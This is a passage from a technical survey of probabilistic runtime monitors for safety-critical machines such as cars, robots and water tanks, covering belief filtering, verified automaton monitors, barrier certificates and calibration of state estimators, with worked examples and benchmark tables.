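Junges and colleagues tested filtering and unrolling on models of an aircraft landing while a vehicle may cross the runway, a robot that must not run out of battery and a robot that must avoid another robot. They simulated 50 traces for each model and required an answer within one second of every reading. The table shows how many traces each method completed up to 500 readings. Filtering here keeps only the corners of the belief set, and unrolling uses exact arithmetic.

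| Model | States | Filtering | Unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, simple sensor | 20,910 | 50 | 50 |
| Airport, two-mode sensor | 20,232 | 0 | 50 |
| Airport, two-mode sensor, larger | 41,820 | 0 | 11 |
| Battery, simple sensor | 45,073 | 50 | 50 |
| Battery, two-mode sensor | 90,145 | 50 | 46 |
| Other robot with a hidden intention | 377,101 | 50 | 45 |
| Other robot often out of view | 1,001 | 25 | 50 |
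| Other robot often out of view, larger | 2,161 | 1 | 49 |

Larger models were not necessarily harder to filter. Filtering completed every trace on the model with 377,101 states, where only a few states were compatible with any given trace, but almost none on a model with 2,161 states, where many were. The two-mode sensor is relevant to learned perception because hidden modes such as "clear" and "foggy" can represent errors that persist from one image to the next. In the airport example, filtering failed completely when such modes were added.

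With unrolling, the monitor must store a model that grows with every reading, so it cannot run indefinitely in fixed memory. Unlikely traces also cause numerical problems, because almost every path returns to the start. A path needs a million attempts on average to match a trace with a probability of one in a million. An approximation that starts from zero and stops too early will then understate the risk.

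In *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026) tested the restart method with ordinary floating-point arithmetic on 318 benchmarks, some of them from runtime monitoring. The method gave wrong results in 171 cases. They counted a result as wrong if its relative error exceeded one in a thousand.

Their replacement removes the loops. To find out whether the risk exceeds a threshold λ, the program maximises

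P(trace and violation) − λ·P(trace)

over the open choices and checks whether the result is positive. For dry, icy, icy and a threshold of 25%, in the original model without the slowing driver, this is 0.325 − 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1875, so the risk is above the threshold. In an unrolled model without loops, one backward pass is enough. To find the risk itself, the program repeats the test with different thresholds and halves the remaining interval each time, which takes at most about twenty rounds for a precision of one in a million.

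Češka and colleagues repeated the airport experiment with traces of 250 readings. Evaluating a whole trace took 0.42 seconds on average, compared with 21.7 seconds for the 2021 program. Part of the speedup came from preparing the model better, since the restart method took 6.7 seconds with the same preparation. Across their four monitoring models, the slowest trace took 1.7 seconds, compared with up to 54 seconds for the 2021 program.

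All these methods assume that the monitor knows when each reading was taken. *CTMCs with Imprecisely Timed Observations* (Badings, Volk and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption for systems that change state at random moments. It treats the unknown times as further open choices and computes an upper bound on the risk.

### Monitors as finite automata

A small onboard computer may lack the time or memory for such calculations, and someone must also check the monitor itself, since it is safety-critical. Van der Maas and Junges therefore do the calculations in advance and compile the results into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that moves from one to another with each reading and sounds the alarm in some of them.

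For the icy road and a threshold of 25%, an automaton with three internal states is enough. The states record whether the car has had zero, one, or at least two icy readings since the last dry one, and the alarm sounds in the last case. One icy reading after a dry one means a risk of 10%, two mean 59%, and further ones raise it more. Any dry reading shows that the car is on the road and resets the count. The automaton gives the right answer for every trace the model can produce, without computing a probability.

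In general, van der Maas and Junges use two thresholds. A trace is safe if its risk is below the lower threshold and unsafe if its risk is above the upper one. Traces in between are inconclusive, and the automaton may treat them either way. They define errors as sets of traces up to a fixed length:

- Missed alarms are the unsafe traces on which the automaton stays silent.
- False alarms are the safe traces on which it sounds the alarm.

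An automaton is correct if both sets are empty. The inconclusive zone allows simpler automata. For example, with thresholds of 5% and 35%, the trace "dry, icy" is inconclusive, so an automaton with only two internal states that sounds the alarm after every icy reading is also correct.

These definitions differ from the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, which count what happens to the car. After three readings, the three-state automaton sounds the alarm in 55% of runs, and in 41% of those the car is still on the road. After two readings, 10% of cars have left the road, and the automaton has not sounded the alarm for any of them. It is still correct, because no monitor with the same readings can tell these cars apart from the others. A proof of correctness therefore guarantees that the automaton applies the threshold properly, but the error rates depend on how much information the sensor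 provides.

### Why checking an automaton is hard

A program can check an automaton on a single trace by running it and comparing its output with the risk computed by filtering. Checking every trace this way is impractical because the number of traces grows exponentially with their length. van der Maas and Junges prove that deciding whether an automaton is correct is coNP-complete. No known algorithm therefore decides this in time polynomial in the size of the model, the size of the automaton and the number of steps, and most computer scientists expect that none exists.

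Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a monitoring problem. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A is true or B is false", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies all of them. In the corresponding hidden Markov model, the readings encode an assignment. The initial hidden state corresponds to a clause chosen at random, and the system ends in a dangerous state if the assignment satisfies that clause. The risk of a trace therefore equals the share of clauses that its assignment satisfies, and a trace with a risk of 100% exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Finding the largest share of clauses that any assignment can satisfy is hard even approximately, so approximating the risk of the most dangerous trace is also hard.

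Deciding whether the readings could ever reveal a fault is easier. *Distinguishing Hidden Markov Chains* (Kiefer and Sistla, 2015) considers two hidden Markov models, such as one of a working machine and one of a faulty machine, and a monitor that must tell which of them produced a single stream of readings. The paper gives a polynomial-time test for whether monitors with arbitrarily small error probabilities exist. If they do, the number of readings they need grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error probability. However, these monitors may wait as long as necessary, so a positive answer does not mean that the alarm comes in time for a fallback.

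### Searching for errors and learning from them

To find missed alarms without listing all traces, van der Maas and Junges turn the search into a planning problem. They combine the hidden Markov model with the automaton, so that each combined state records where the car is and the automaton's state. They unroll the combined model up to the maximum length and treat the next reading as a choice. For example, a plan that chooses "icy" at the second step sends every path with a different reading at that step back to the start.

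The plan must choose the same reading in every state at a given step, because a trace contains only one reading per step. Each plan that follows this rule corresponds to exactly one trace. If a plan reaches the dangerous outcome with a probability above the threshold while the automaton raises no alarm, its trace is a missed alarm. The search for false alarms works the same way, with the alarm on and a safe outcome as the target.

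The program PAYNT carries out the search. Češka and colleagues explain that it first drops the rule and allows a plan to use different readings in different states, which can only raise the maximum probability. If this maximum is still below the threshold, the program has cleared all traces at once. If not, it splits the plans into two groups and examines each separately. In the worst case, it needs exponentially many splits.

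The same search helps to construct automata. The learning algorithm L* selects traces, and forward filtering determines whether the alarm should sound after each one. Once L* has enough results, it builds an automaton, and the verifier searches for an error. Suppose the first automaton for the icy road never sounds the alarm. The verifier might return the trace dry, icy, icy, which has a risk of 59%, and L* would use this counterexample to improve the automaton. The process ends when the verifier proves that no errors remain. *Active Learning of Runtime Monitors Under Uncertainty* (Junges, Seshia and Torfah, 2024) describes an earlier version of this loop, which looked for errors by sampling traces and so could not prove their absence.

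van der Maas and Junges measured the difference on 38 benchmarks. The learner with the verifier produced a correct automaton whenever it finished. A baseline that tested each proposal on up to 100,000 sampled traces instead produced automata with missed alarms in 6 of the 38 cases, though none with false alarms. Sampling tends to overlook rare traces. One that occurs in a millionth of all runs has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 100,000 samples. For the same reason, the practical harm from some of these missed alarms may be small, since the definition of correctness counts every trace equally, however unlikely it is.

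Neither learner was consistently faster. Allowing an inconclusive zone between 10% and 35%, instead of a single threshold of 30%, made the verified automata two to five times smaller.

In the battery benchmark, the verifier took 6 seconds to prove that an automaton with 31 internal states had no missed alarms and another 6 to rule out false alarms. Van der Maas and Junges put the number of traces covered at 10²². They list 72 possible readings and at most ten readings per trace, which would allow only about 4 × 10¹⁸ traces, but either number is too large for a program to check the traces one by one.

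Other checks were much slower, such as proving the absence of missed alarms for an airport automaton with 394 internal states, which took 21 minutes. The main obstacle is trace length. A check for false alarms on a three-state icy-road model took less than a second for traces of up to 10 readings and 21 minutes for traces of up to 25. At ten readings per second, 25 readings cover two and a half seconds of driving, and the proof gives no guarantee for longer traces. The loop-free method of Češka and colleagues has since made such checks faster. With exact arithmetic, it reduced the time from 631 to 204 seconds for one airport automaton and from 361 to 39 seconds for another.

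### If the model is wrong

In all these experiments, the models that the monitors used also generated the traces. The results therefore show how fast the monitors are and how faithfully they follow the model, but not whether the model fits a real machine.

Suppose that cars on a real road slide off dry stretches with probability 3/10 instead of the model's 1/10. The risk after the sequence dry, icy is then 30%, above the 25% threshold, but the three-state automaton raises no alarm. The proof of its correctness is still valid because it applies only to the model.

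Some traces are impossible under the model. The icy-road car never goes from one dry stretch directly to another, so the readings dry, dry have a probability of zero. If a real sensor produced them, the filter would divide zero by zero. Junges and colleagues set this quotient to zero for convenience, which makes the calculated risk zero. van der Maas and Junges classify impossible traces as safe and describe this as an arbitrary decision. In a deployed monitor, it would be more cautious to classify them as unsafe, because observing one is clear evidence that the model is wrong.

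Most errors are less obvious, especially with a learned detector, whose error probabilities engineers can only estimate from data. Skurka and colleagues say that a key challenge for this approach is getting an accurate enough model, and they use interval hidden Markov models, which replace single transition probabilities with ranges.

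## Proof from barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a single function B of the state, and its value at the current state is an upper bound on the risk. Engineers find B in advance, so during operation, given the current state, a monitor only has to evaluate B. This avoids listing the states of a finite model, which can number in the millions for a machine with several continuous variables.

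B must satisfy three conditions:

- B(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
- B(x) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state.
- From every safe state, the expected value of B after one step is no higher than its present value. With x' for the next state, E[B(x')] ≤ B(x).

Suppose a robot's distance from its path either halves or grows by 40% at each step, with equal probability, and the robot is unsafe at 1 metre or more. The function B(x) = x meets all three conditions, because the expected next distance is (0.5x + 1.4x)/2 = 0.95x. If the robot is now 0.5 metres from the path, the probability that it ever becomes unsafe is at most 50%.

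### Ville's inequality

A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is never higher than its present value. A gambler's money is one example if the gambler plays only fair or unfavourable games. If the gambler starts with 50 euros and cannot borrow, the chance of ever holding 100 euros is at most 50%.

Ville proved the general result in 1939. A nonnegative supermartingale starting at M has probability at most M/a of reaching a level a > 0 at any time. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) points out that this is strictly stronger than Markov's inequality, which gives the same bound only for a single time chosen in advance.

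The proof is short, and *SCARCE* (2026) gives it in full. For a barrier certificate it runs as follows:

1. Freeze the value of B when the system first enters an unsafe state. Before that moment the expected value never rises, and afterwards it stays constant. After N steps, the average over all possible runs is therefore at most B(x), where x is the starting state.
2. In runs that have become unsafe by then, the frozen value is at least 1. In all others it is at least 0. The average is therefore at least the probability of having become unsafe within N steps.
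3. That probability is thus at most B(x). Since this holds for every N, B(x) also bounds the probability of ever becoming unsafe.

If the model is correct and the monitor observes the state exactly, the bound is never below the true risk, so the monitor is cautious in the sense of Skurka and colleagues. A monitor that has only a belief over states can still obtain a valid bound by averaging B over that belief.

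### A bound for a finite horizon

Many systems have no useful certificate of this kind. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) note in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that when Gaussian noise disturbs the state at every step, the probability of staying safe forever can be zero. In that case, any valid B is at least 1 everywhere.

Engineers therefore fix a horizon of T steps and let the expected value rise by up to c per step:

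E[B(x')] ≤ B(x) + c

P(unsafe within T steps) ≤ B(x) + cT

The second line follows from adding c to B for every remaining step, which gives B(X(t)) + c(T − t) at time t. The first term rises by at most c per step on average and the second falls by c, so the sum is a supermartingale. It starts at B(x) + cT and is at least 1 in unsafe states, so Ville's inequality applies. *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues, 2023) credits the bound to earlier work on supermartingales.

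Consider a system with the equation x' = 0.9x + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. It is safe while |x| is below 1. With B(x) = x², the expected next value is

E[B(x')] = 0.81x² + 0.05² = 0.81x² + 0.0025

This exceeds x² by at most 0.0025, so c = 0.0025. The bound over ten steps is x² + 0.025, which is 2.5% from x = 0 and 38.5% from x = 0.6. The true risk is negligible in both cases, because the system pulls x back towards zero and the noise is small. Even from x = 0.6, fewer than one run in 100 billion becomes unsafe within ten steps.

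### How a loose bound causes false alarms

If the alarm is set to sound when the bound exceeds 10%, it sounds whenever |x| is above about 0.27. In a long run, noise pushes the system past this point at about 1.7% of steps, and almost all of these alarms are false. With a threshold of 1%, the alarm would sound at every step, since the bound is never below 2.5%. For a horizon of 400 steps, cT alone is 1, so the bound is uninformative in every state.

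A different function can give much tighter bounds for the same system. With B(x) = x⁴, c falls to about 0.00013, and the ten-step bounds are 0.13% from x = 0 and 13% from x = 0.6. At a threshold of 10%, the alarm sounds at about one step in a million. With B(x) = x⁸, the bound from x = 0.6 falls to 1.7%.

Raising the threshold for x² would also remove the false alarms here, but the bound cannot be used to determine how far to raise it. With several state variables, a loose certificate may also rank states incorrectly by risk, and changing the threshold would not correct the ranking.

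Laurenti and Lahijanian attribute the bound's looseness to two sources. One is the shape of B, which ideally would be close to 0 on safe states and 1 on unsafe ones. The other is c, which must be large enough for the worst safe state but applies to all of them. In the example, the average rise in B = x² is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.0025. At x = 0.6, B falls by 0.066 on average, but the bound still adds 0.0025 for every step.

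A computer can search for a better B among polynomials. The search requires expressions such as B(x) + c − E[B(x')] to be sums of squares, which cannot be negative. For B = x² in the example, this expression is 0.19x², which is a square. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the coefficients that give the lowest bound.

Laurenti and Lahijanian compared several methods on the system x' = x + noise, with the same safe range. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, and x starts within 0.25 of zero. The table shows their ten-step safety probabilities converted to risks. The interval models divide the safe range into cells and give each transition probability as an interval.

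| Method | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 2 | 99.9% |
| Polynomial of degree 4 | 17.3% |
| Polynomial of degree 16 | 16.1% |
| Neural network | 19.8% |
| Interval model, cells 0.1 wide | 24.9% |
| Interval model, cells 0.02 wide | 2.5% |
| True risk | 1.2% |

The poor result for degree 2 must come from the search procedure, because B = x² satisfies the conditions with c = 0.01 and gives 0.25² + 10 × 0.01 = 16.25%. Higher degrees hardly improve on that. The finer interval model comes close to the true value with 100 cells, but a four-dimensional system would need 100 million cells of the same width.

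If B depends on time as well as on the state, no constant c is needed. *Unsafe Probabilities and Risk Contours for Stochastic Processes using Convex Optimization* (Miller, Tacchi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best bound from such functions equals the true risk under certain conditions, including bounded state sets and a finite horizon. In a two-variable example with ten steps and a known starting point, the bound was 100% with polynomials of degree 4, 16% with degree 6 and 0.07% with degree 12. When the start could lie anywhere in a circle of radius 0.4, the bound at degree 12 was 40%. The computation grows quickly with the degree and the number of variables, so it should be done during design. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) also tightens the bound, by relaxing unnecessary requirements that earlier conditions placed on unsafe states.

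### Adding live observations

If the sensors show only roughly where the system is, the monitor cannot simply insert the state into B. Feng, An and Xu (2025), in *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions*, treat each observation as a set that contains the current state. They assume a known model with a known noise distribution, and that the system has been safe so far. The probability of a future violation is then a ratio:

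P(violation | observations) = P(violation and observations) / P(observations)

If p is an upper bound on the numerator and q is a positive lower bound on the denominator, the probability of staying safe is at least 1 − p/q. The bound p comes from a function V of time and state whose expected value does not rise along runs that match the observations, and q comes from a function W of time and state whose expected value does not fall along such runs.

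Before operation, semidefinite programming finds an ordinary barrier certificate v for the time after the latest observation. With each new observation, the monitor does the following:

1. For the step after the latest observation, it sets V = v and W = 1 in every state.
2. It works backwards to the start of the run and replaces both functions at each step by their expected values one step later. At observation times it sets them to zero outside the observed set, and at other times it sets them to zero in unsafe states.
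3. It takes p as the largest value of V over the possible starting states and q as the smallest value of W.

The robot that starts 0.5 metres from its path might have a sensor that reports only whether the distance is above 0.5 metres. After one step the distance is 0.25 or 0.7 metres. If the sensor reports "above", then q = 0.5 and p = 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.3325, so the risk is at most p/q = 66.5%. If it reports "not above", the bound is about 24%. Without the history, "above" could mean any distance above 0.5 metres, up to the 1-metre limit, and the bound from B(x) = x would be close to 100%.

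Feng and colleagues tested the method on nine simulated systems with one to three state variables. Seven tests concern safety, and the other two, descent and equil, concern reaching a target before entering the unsafe region. The table shows the guaranteed probability of success and the computing time on a laptop.

| System | Bound without observations | Bound after five observations | Time in advance | Time online, five observations |
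|---|---|---|---|---|
| arch | 0.813 | 0.574 | 2.39 s | 0.51 s |
| descent | 0.704 | 0.124 | 0.78 s | 1.12 s |
| osc | 0.436 | 0.873 | 1.49 s | 0.62 s |
| vanderpol-1 | 0.343 | 0.227 | 1.57 s | 0.23 s |
| vanderpol-2 | 0.158 | 0.567 | 1.78 s | 0.21 s |
| liederivative | 0.246 | 0.056 | 6.80 s | 1.76 s |
| equil | 0.357 | 0.087 | 1.60 s | 3.72 s |
| lyapunov | 0.226 | 0.308 | 8.63 s | 2.50 s |
| lotka | 0.504 | 0.963 | 14.96 s | 5.62 s |

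The bound rose in four systems and fell in five. Feng and colleagues interpret these changes as adaptation to the observations, and a bound should fall when the system moves towards danger. But they do not report the true conditional probabilities, so a fall could also mean that the bound has become looser.

In the descent system, the method's bound on the probability of entering the unsafe region rose from 29.6% to 87.6%, and only looseness can explain the rise. According to the published equation, the system's single variable never increases. It starts near 1 and the unsafe region lies near 3, so the system can never enter that region. One possible reason for the looseness is that p and q come from different starting states, which makes p/q larger than the ratio for any single start. A monitor could limit this effect by also computing the highest value of v within the latest observed set,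 which is another valid bound, and reporting the smaller of the two.

The online calculation also becomes slower as a run continues, because each update goes back to the start of the run. With two observations, every update took at most 0.05 seconds, but with five observations, updates took more than a second in five of the nine systems.

### Neural networks as certificates

Polynomials of low degree cannot take every shape that a good certificate might need. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, use a neural network as B instead. Training such a network requires a loss, a number that measures how badly it violates the conditions. A simple loss samples many states and adds up two kinds of error:

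- max(0, 1 − B(x)) for each unsafe state
- max(0, E[B(x')] − B(x) − c) for each safe state

The network's last layer can ensure that B is never negative. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and some methods train the controller at the same time. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* (2023) computes the loss from the sampled states and a model of the dynamics.

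A loss of zero does not prove that the conditions hold between the sampled states, so a second program, the verifier, checks them everywhere. If it finds a state that violates them, it adds that state to the training data as a counterexample, and training resumes. The verifier in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) can also check the area around a suspected violation on a finer grid, in case the violation appears only because the first grid was too coarse.

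Such a grid check relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. Suppose B changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the distance between two nearby states after one step under the same noise is at most 0.9 times what it was before. Within 0.01 of a grid point, E[B(x')] − B(x) can differ from its value at that point by at most 2 × (0.9 + 1) × 0.01 = 0.038. If the condition holds at the grid point with a margin of at least 0.038, it holds throughout the neighbourhood. If it holds there with no margin, the engineer can add 0.038 to c, but over ten steps this raises the risk bound by 38 percentage points. Halving the grid spacing halves the required margin but multiplies the number of points by 16 in four dimensions.

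The check needs a model because the third condition concerns the next state from every safe state, but recordings contain only the states the machine visited. The verifier in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022), which certifies stability, therefore takes the equation of motion, the noise distribution and a Lipschitz constant as inputs. For the braking car, the next state also depends on whether the detector finds the obstacle, so the verifier would need the detection probability at every distance and speed.

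Some methods replace part of the model with data and an assumption. Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues assume that the equation of motion is known but the noise distribution is not, and use independent noise samples to compute a certificate that holds with a chosen confidence. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) derives a model from a single recorded run, which must be sufficiently varied, and checks the neural certificate against that model.

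*Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) needs no model and treats systems without noise, but it assumes that the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics is known. It calls this assumption reasonable because methods exist for estimating the constant from data. However, the largest rate of change between sampled pairs of states is only a lower bound on the constant, as *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) acknowledges. For example, if a car's data include no samples from a small icy patch where it responds very differently, the estimate is too low and the proof may fail there.

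A wrong model can invalidate even a simple certificate. If the model is x' = 0.9x + noise but the real system follows x' = 1.05x + noise, the real system drifts away from zero. From x = 0.6, the certificate B = x² still bounds the ten-step risk at 38.5%, but the true risk is at least 45%. Cao and colleagues warn that a learned certificate can also appear sound on its training data and fail elsewhere. For this reason, both they and Giacobbe and colleagues test certificates during operation.

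## Model checking in advance, combined with live state estimates

A barrier certificate avoids listing a machine's states, but its bound is often loose. Model checking can give tighter values, but it is too slow to run while a car is braking. Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) therefore run the model checker before operation and store a table of safety probabilities for every state and command. During operation, the monitor combines this table with the state estimator's output.

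Forward filtering in the icy-road example is similar, since that monitor also averages risks that a model checker computed beforehand. But the icy-road model has three states and specifies every probability, whereas here the state is continuous and the estimator can be any program that outputs a belief, including a learned one.

### Building the table

As with the braking car, engineers first divide the state space into boxes. The next box can be any box that at least one state in the current box can reach in one step.

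Suppose a water tank loses 4.3 units per step and the boxes are 1 unit wide. A level between 50 and 51 falls to between 45.7 and 46.7, so the next box is either 45–46 or 46–47. The model checker may pick the lower box every time, and the level in the model then falls by 5 units per step. After ten steps without refilling, a real tank that started between 50 and 51 still holds at least 7 units, but one path in the model ends with an empty tank.

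The boxes therefore cannot make the monitor miss a danger, but the additional paths cause false alarms, as the open choices did on the icy road. Narrower boxes cause fewer false alarms, but with two tanks, boxes a tenth as wide would make the table 100 times as large.

No equation describes the sensor and estimator errors, so Cleaveland and colleagues measure them in simulation. They record the difference between the estimated and the true state, and turn these errors into a histogram. For a car, the histogram might show that the estimated speed is 2 to 3 metres per second too high with probability 1/7.

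The model checker then combines the boxes, the controller and the histogram, and computes

G(s, u) = the lowest probability of staying safe for T steps from box s under command u,

where "lowest" refers to all ways of settling the open choices. The table includes the command because the monitor knows which one the controller has just chosen.

### Looking up the risk

The simpler of two monitors looks up the table value for the estimator's best guess of the state. The other averages the table over the belief b:

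reported safety = sum over all states s of b(s) × G(s, u)

Suppose the belief gives three states the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their table values are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.40. The average weighted by the belief is 0.693 + 0.180 + 0.040 = 0.913, so the reported risk is 8.7%. Using only the most likely state would give 0.99, a risk of 1%. Most of the 8.7% comes from the least likely state. If the alarm threshold is 5%, only the monitor that uses the belief raises an alarm.

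Cleaveland and colleagues use the mean of the belief as their best guess of the state, but the mean can be more misleading than the most likely state. For example, if a tank is equally likely to be at level 5 or level 95, the mean is 50, a safe level that has zero probability under the belief.

### The theorem and its proof

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the monitor that averages over the belief is conservative under three assumptions:

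- **Conservative model.** For every state and command, the machine's true safety probability is at least the table value.
- **Calibrated estimator.** Whenever the estimator gives a state s the probability p, the machine is in that state with probability p. In symbols, P(X = s | b(s) = p) = p.
- **Independence.** Once the true state is known, the monitor's report carries no further information about future safety.

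The conclusion is that P(safe | p̂ = p) ≥ p for every p, where p̂ is the reported safety. The proof has three steps:

1. Split the safety probability according to the true state. P(safe | p̂ = p) is the sum over all states of P(safe | X = s, p̂ = p) × P(X = s | p̂ = p).
2. Replace the first factor with P(safe | X = s), using independence, and the second with b(s), using calibration.
3. Replace P(safe | X = s) with the table value, which is no higher. The sum is then the monitor's report p.

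Cleaveland and colleagues cannot prove that their table is conservative. The boxes cover every possible motion, but the histogram only approximates the average behaviour of the sensor and estimator. If large errors occur mostly when a tank is nearly full, an average over all levels understates them where they matter. They add that it is often unclear whether raising or lowering the error probabilities would make the model more cautious. In 2025, Cleaveland and colleagues wrote that the earlier study had only assumed its perception model to be conservative, and they developed one that they proved conservative.

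### Why calibration for each state is not enough

The second step of the proof has a gap. It requires the whole belief to be right, on average, at the moments when the monitor gives a particular report, but the calibration assumption concerns only one state at a time.

*Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that shows the difference. A classifier outputs six different predictions for three classes, each prediction equally often. Here the classes are states A, B and C, with table values of 0.40, 0.99 and 0.90, and the table is exact.

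| Belief in A, B, C | Actual frequencies | Reported safety | Actual safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 87.7% | 81.8% |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.3 | 90.4% | 96.3% |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 75.9% | 81.8% |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 80.4% | 74.5% |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 | 60.9% | 55.0% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 62.7% | 68.6% |

Each state passes the calibration test. For example, state A has probability 0.1 in the first two rows, and its actual frequencies there are 0.2 and 0, which average 0.1. Yet three of the six reports overstate safety by 5.9 percentage points. The reports average 76.3%, the same as the average safety, so calibrating each state prevents overstatement on average here, but not in individual reports.

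A stronger property, distribution calibration, closes this gap. It requires that whenever the estimator outputs a belief q, every state s occurs with probability q(s):

P(X = s | b = q) = q(s) for every state s and every belief q

Several beliefs can lead to the same report p. Under this condition, the average table value is p for each of these beliefs and for any mixture of them. If the command depends on more than the belief, the condition must also hold for each command separately. This matters for the water tanks, whose controller remembers whether it is already filling a tank.

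An exact Bayesian filter with a correct model is distribution calibrated. *Programming and Reasoning in Partially Observable Probabilistic Environments* (2025) proves this for programs that track a hidden state, showing that when such a program ends with a given belief, the true state is distributed according to that belief. There is no such proof for a neural network that estimates the state.

A distribution-calibrated estimator, like a calibrated monitor, can be uninformative. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) gives the example of an estimator that ignores its observations and always outputs the overall frequencies.

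Testing for distribution calibration requires a lot of data. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* that the number of samples needed grows with the number of different predictions, because each one needs its own test. A belief over 101 water levels can take about 47 trillion forms even if every probability is a multiple of 10%.

Zhao and colleagues propose a weaker property, decision calibration, which requires only that a user who chooses an action from the prediction can correctly calculate the average loss. A monitor's user has two actions, to sound the alarm or not. For a fixed command, decision calibration for all two-action problems is enough to repair the second step, because the average report then equals the average table value of the true state on each side of any alarm threshold.

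*Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) gives a similar result for controllers that plan with forecasts. Forecast errors bias a plan's calculated value only to the extent that they affect that value. Likewise, confusing two states with the same table value does no harm in the monitor.

Engineers can use this in a simulator, where they know the true state. They collect all moments with a report near 90%, look up the true state's table value at each moment, and check that these values average at least 90%. This requires data for each range of reports, not for each belief.

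### Estimates that influence the future

The independence assumption is doubtful because the controller acts on the estimate, so an error in the estimate can change what happens next even if the true state is the same.

Suppose a tank is at level 88 and the controller filling it should stop at 90. If the controller's estimate of the level is accurate, the tank stays safe with probability 99%. If the estimate is about 74, the controller keeps filling and the probability falls to 80%. If one in ten estimates at this level is that low, the average probability of staying safe is 97.1%, which the table can correctly store.

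Now the estimator outputs a belief of 95% for level 73 and 5% for level 88, and this belief is perfectly calibrated. At level 73, the tank is safe with probability 99.9%. The monitor reports a risk of

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2.9% = 0.24%

But with this belief the estimate is about 74, so if the tank is really at 88, the controller will overfill it with a probability of 20%. The true risk is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.1%

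The monitor understates the risk by a factor of more than four, even though the belief and the table's average for every state are correct.

The problem arises because the table omits the estimator's memory. The model treats each error as a new draw from the histogram, whereas a filter that is wrong at one step tends to remain wrong at the next. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) explicitly makes a similar assumption, that the distribution of estimates depends only on the current state and the environment condition.

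One remedy is to require each table value to hold regardless of what the estimator's memory contains. The entry for level 88 would then be 80%, which would cause more false alarms at that level. With such a table and an exact belief, the monitor would be cautious for every trace without the independence assumption. This is the stronger property that Skurka and colleagues define.

Engineers could instead add the estimated levels to the table. For two tanks with 101 levels each, this would make the table 10,201 times as large. Filling it would take about 28 years at the speed of the original calculation.

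*How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) predicts safety directly from recent images, without the table. It notes that the controller's past and present outputs also carry information about safety.

### The water-tank study

The 2023 study tests the method on two simulated tanks, each with a capacity of 100 units. Both lose 4.3 units per step, and a single source can add 13.5 units per step to one of them. A tank requests water when its estimated level falls below 10 and stops when the estimate reaches 90. The sensor adds Gaussian noise to the true level and sometimes wrongly reads "empty" or "full". The system has no neural network. A Bayesian filter computes the belief and sends the belief's mean to the controller.

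Cleaveland and colleagues built the error histogram from 100 simulated runs of 50 steps each. Model checking the 51,005 starting conditions took about 24 hours. They then simulated 500 test runs, also of 50 steps, that started with tank levels between 40 and 60. In 74 runs, a tank ran dry or overflowed. In one of these, a tank overflowed at step 42. The reported safety began to fall around step 30, shortly before the overflow came within the ten-step horizon.

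The researchers compared three monitors. One looked up the mean of the belief, one averaged the table over the belief, and one looked up the true state, which is possible only in a simulator. They used four measures:

- The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the reports into ten bins, each 10 percentage points wide. For each bin it takes the gap between the average report and the share of safe outcomes, and then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin.
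- The expected conservative calibration error (ECCE), which the study introduces, includes only the bins in which the average report is too high. It therefore measures overconfidence.
- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the reported safety and the outcome, which counts as 1 if safe and 0 if not.
- The area under the ROC curve (AUC) measures how well the reports separate safe from unsafe moments.

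For example, suppose a monitor makes 1,000 reports. In 900 of them, the reported probability of safety averages 97%, and 96% turn out safe. In the other 100, it averages 65%, and 75% turn out safe. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019. The ECCE is 0.009 because it leaves out the second group, where the monitor was too cautious.

| Monitor | ECE | ECCE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
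| Mean of the belief | 0.0157 | 0.0082 | 0.0292 | 0.828 |
| Whole belief | 0.0025 | 0.0009 | 0.0275 | 0.867 |
| True state | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0273 | 0.870 |

Using the whole belief instead of the mean reduced the two calibration errors and better separated safe from unsafe moments. The errors that remain are too small to distinguish from zero with 500 runs. The number of failed runs would typically vary by chance by about eight from one set of 500 to the next. Each failure affects up to ten steps, so the share of safe moments would vary by about 0.3 percentage points, which is more than the monitor's ECE of 0.25 points.

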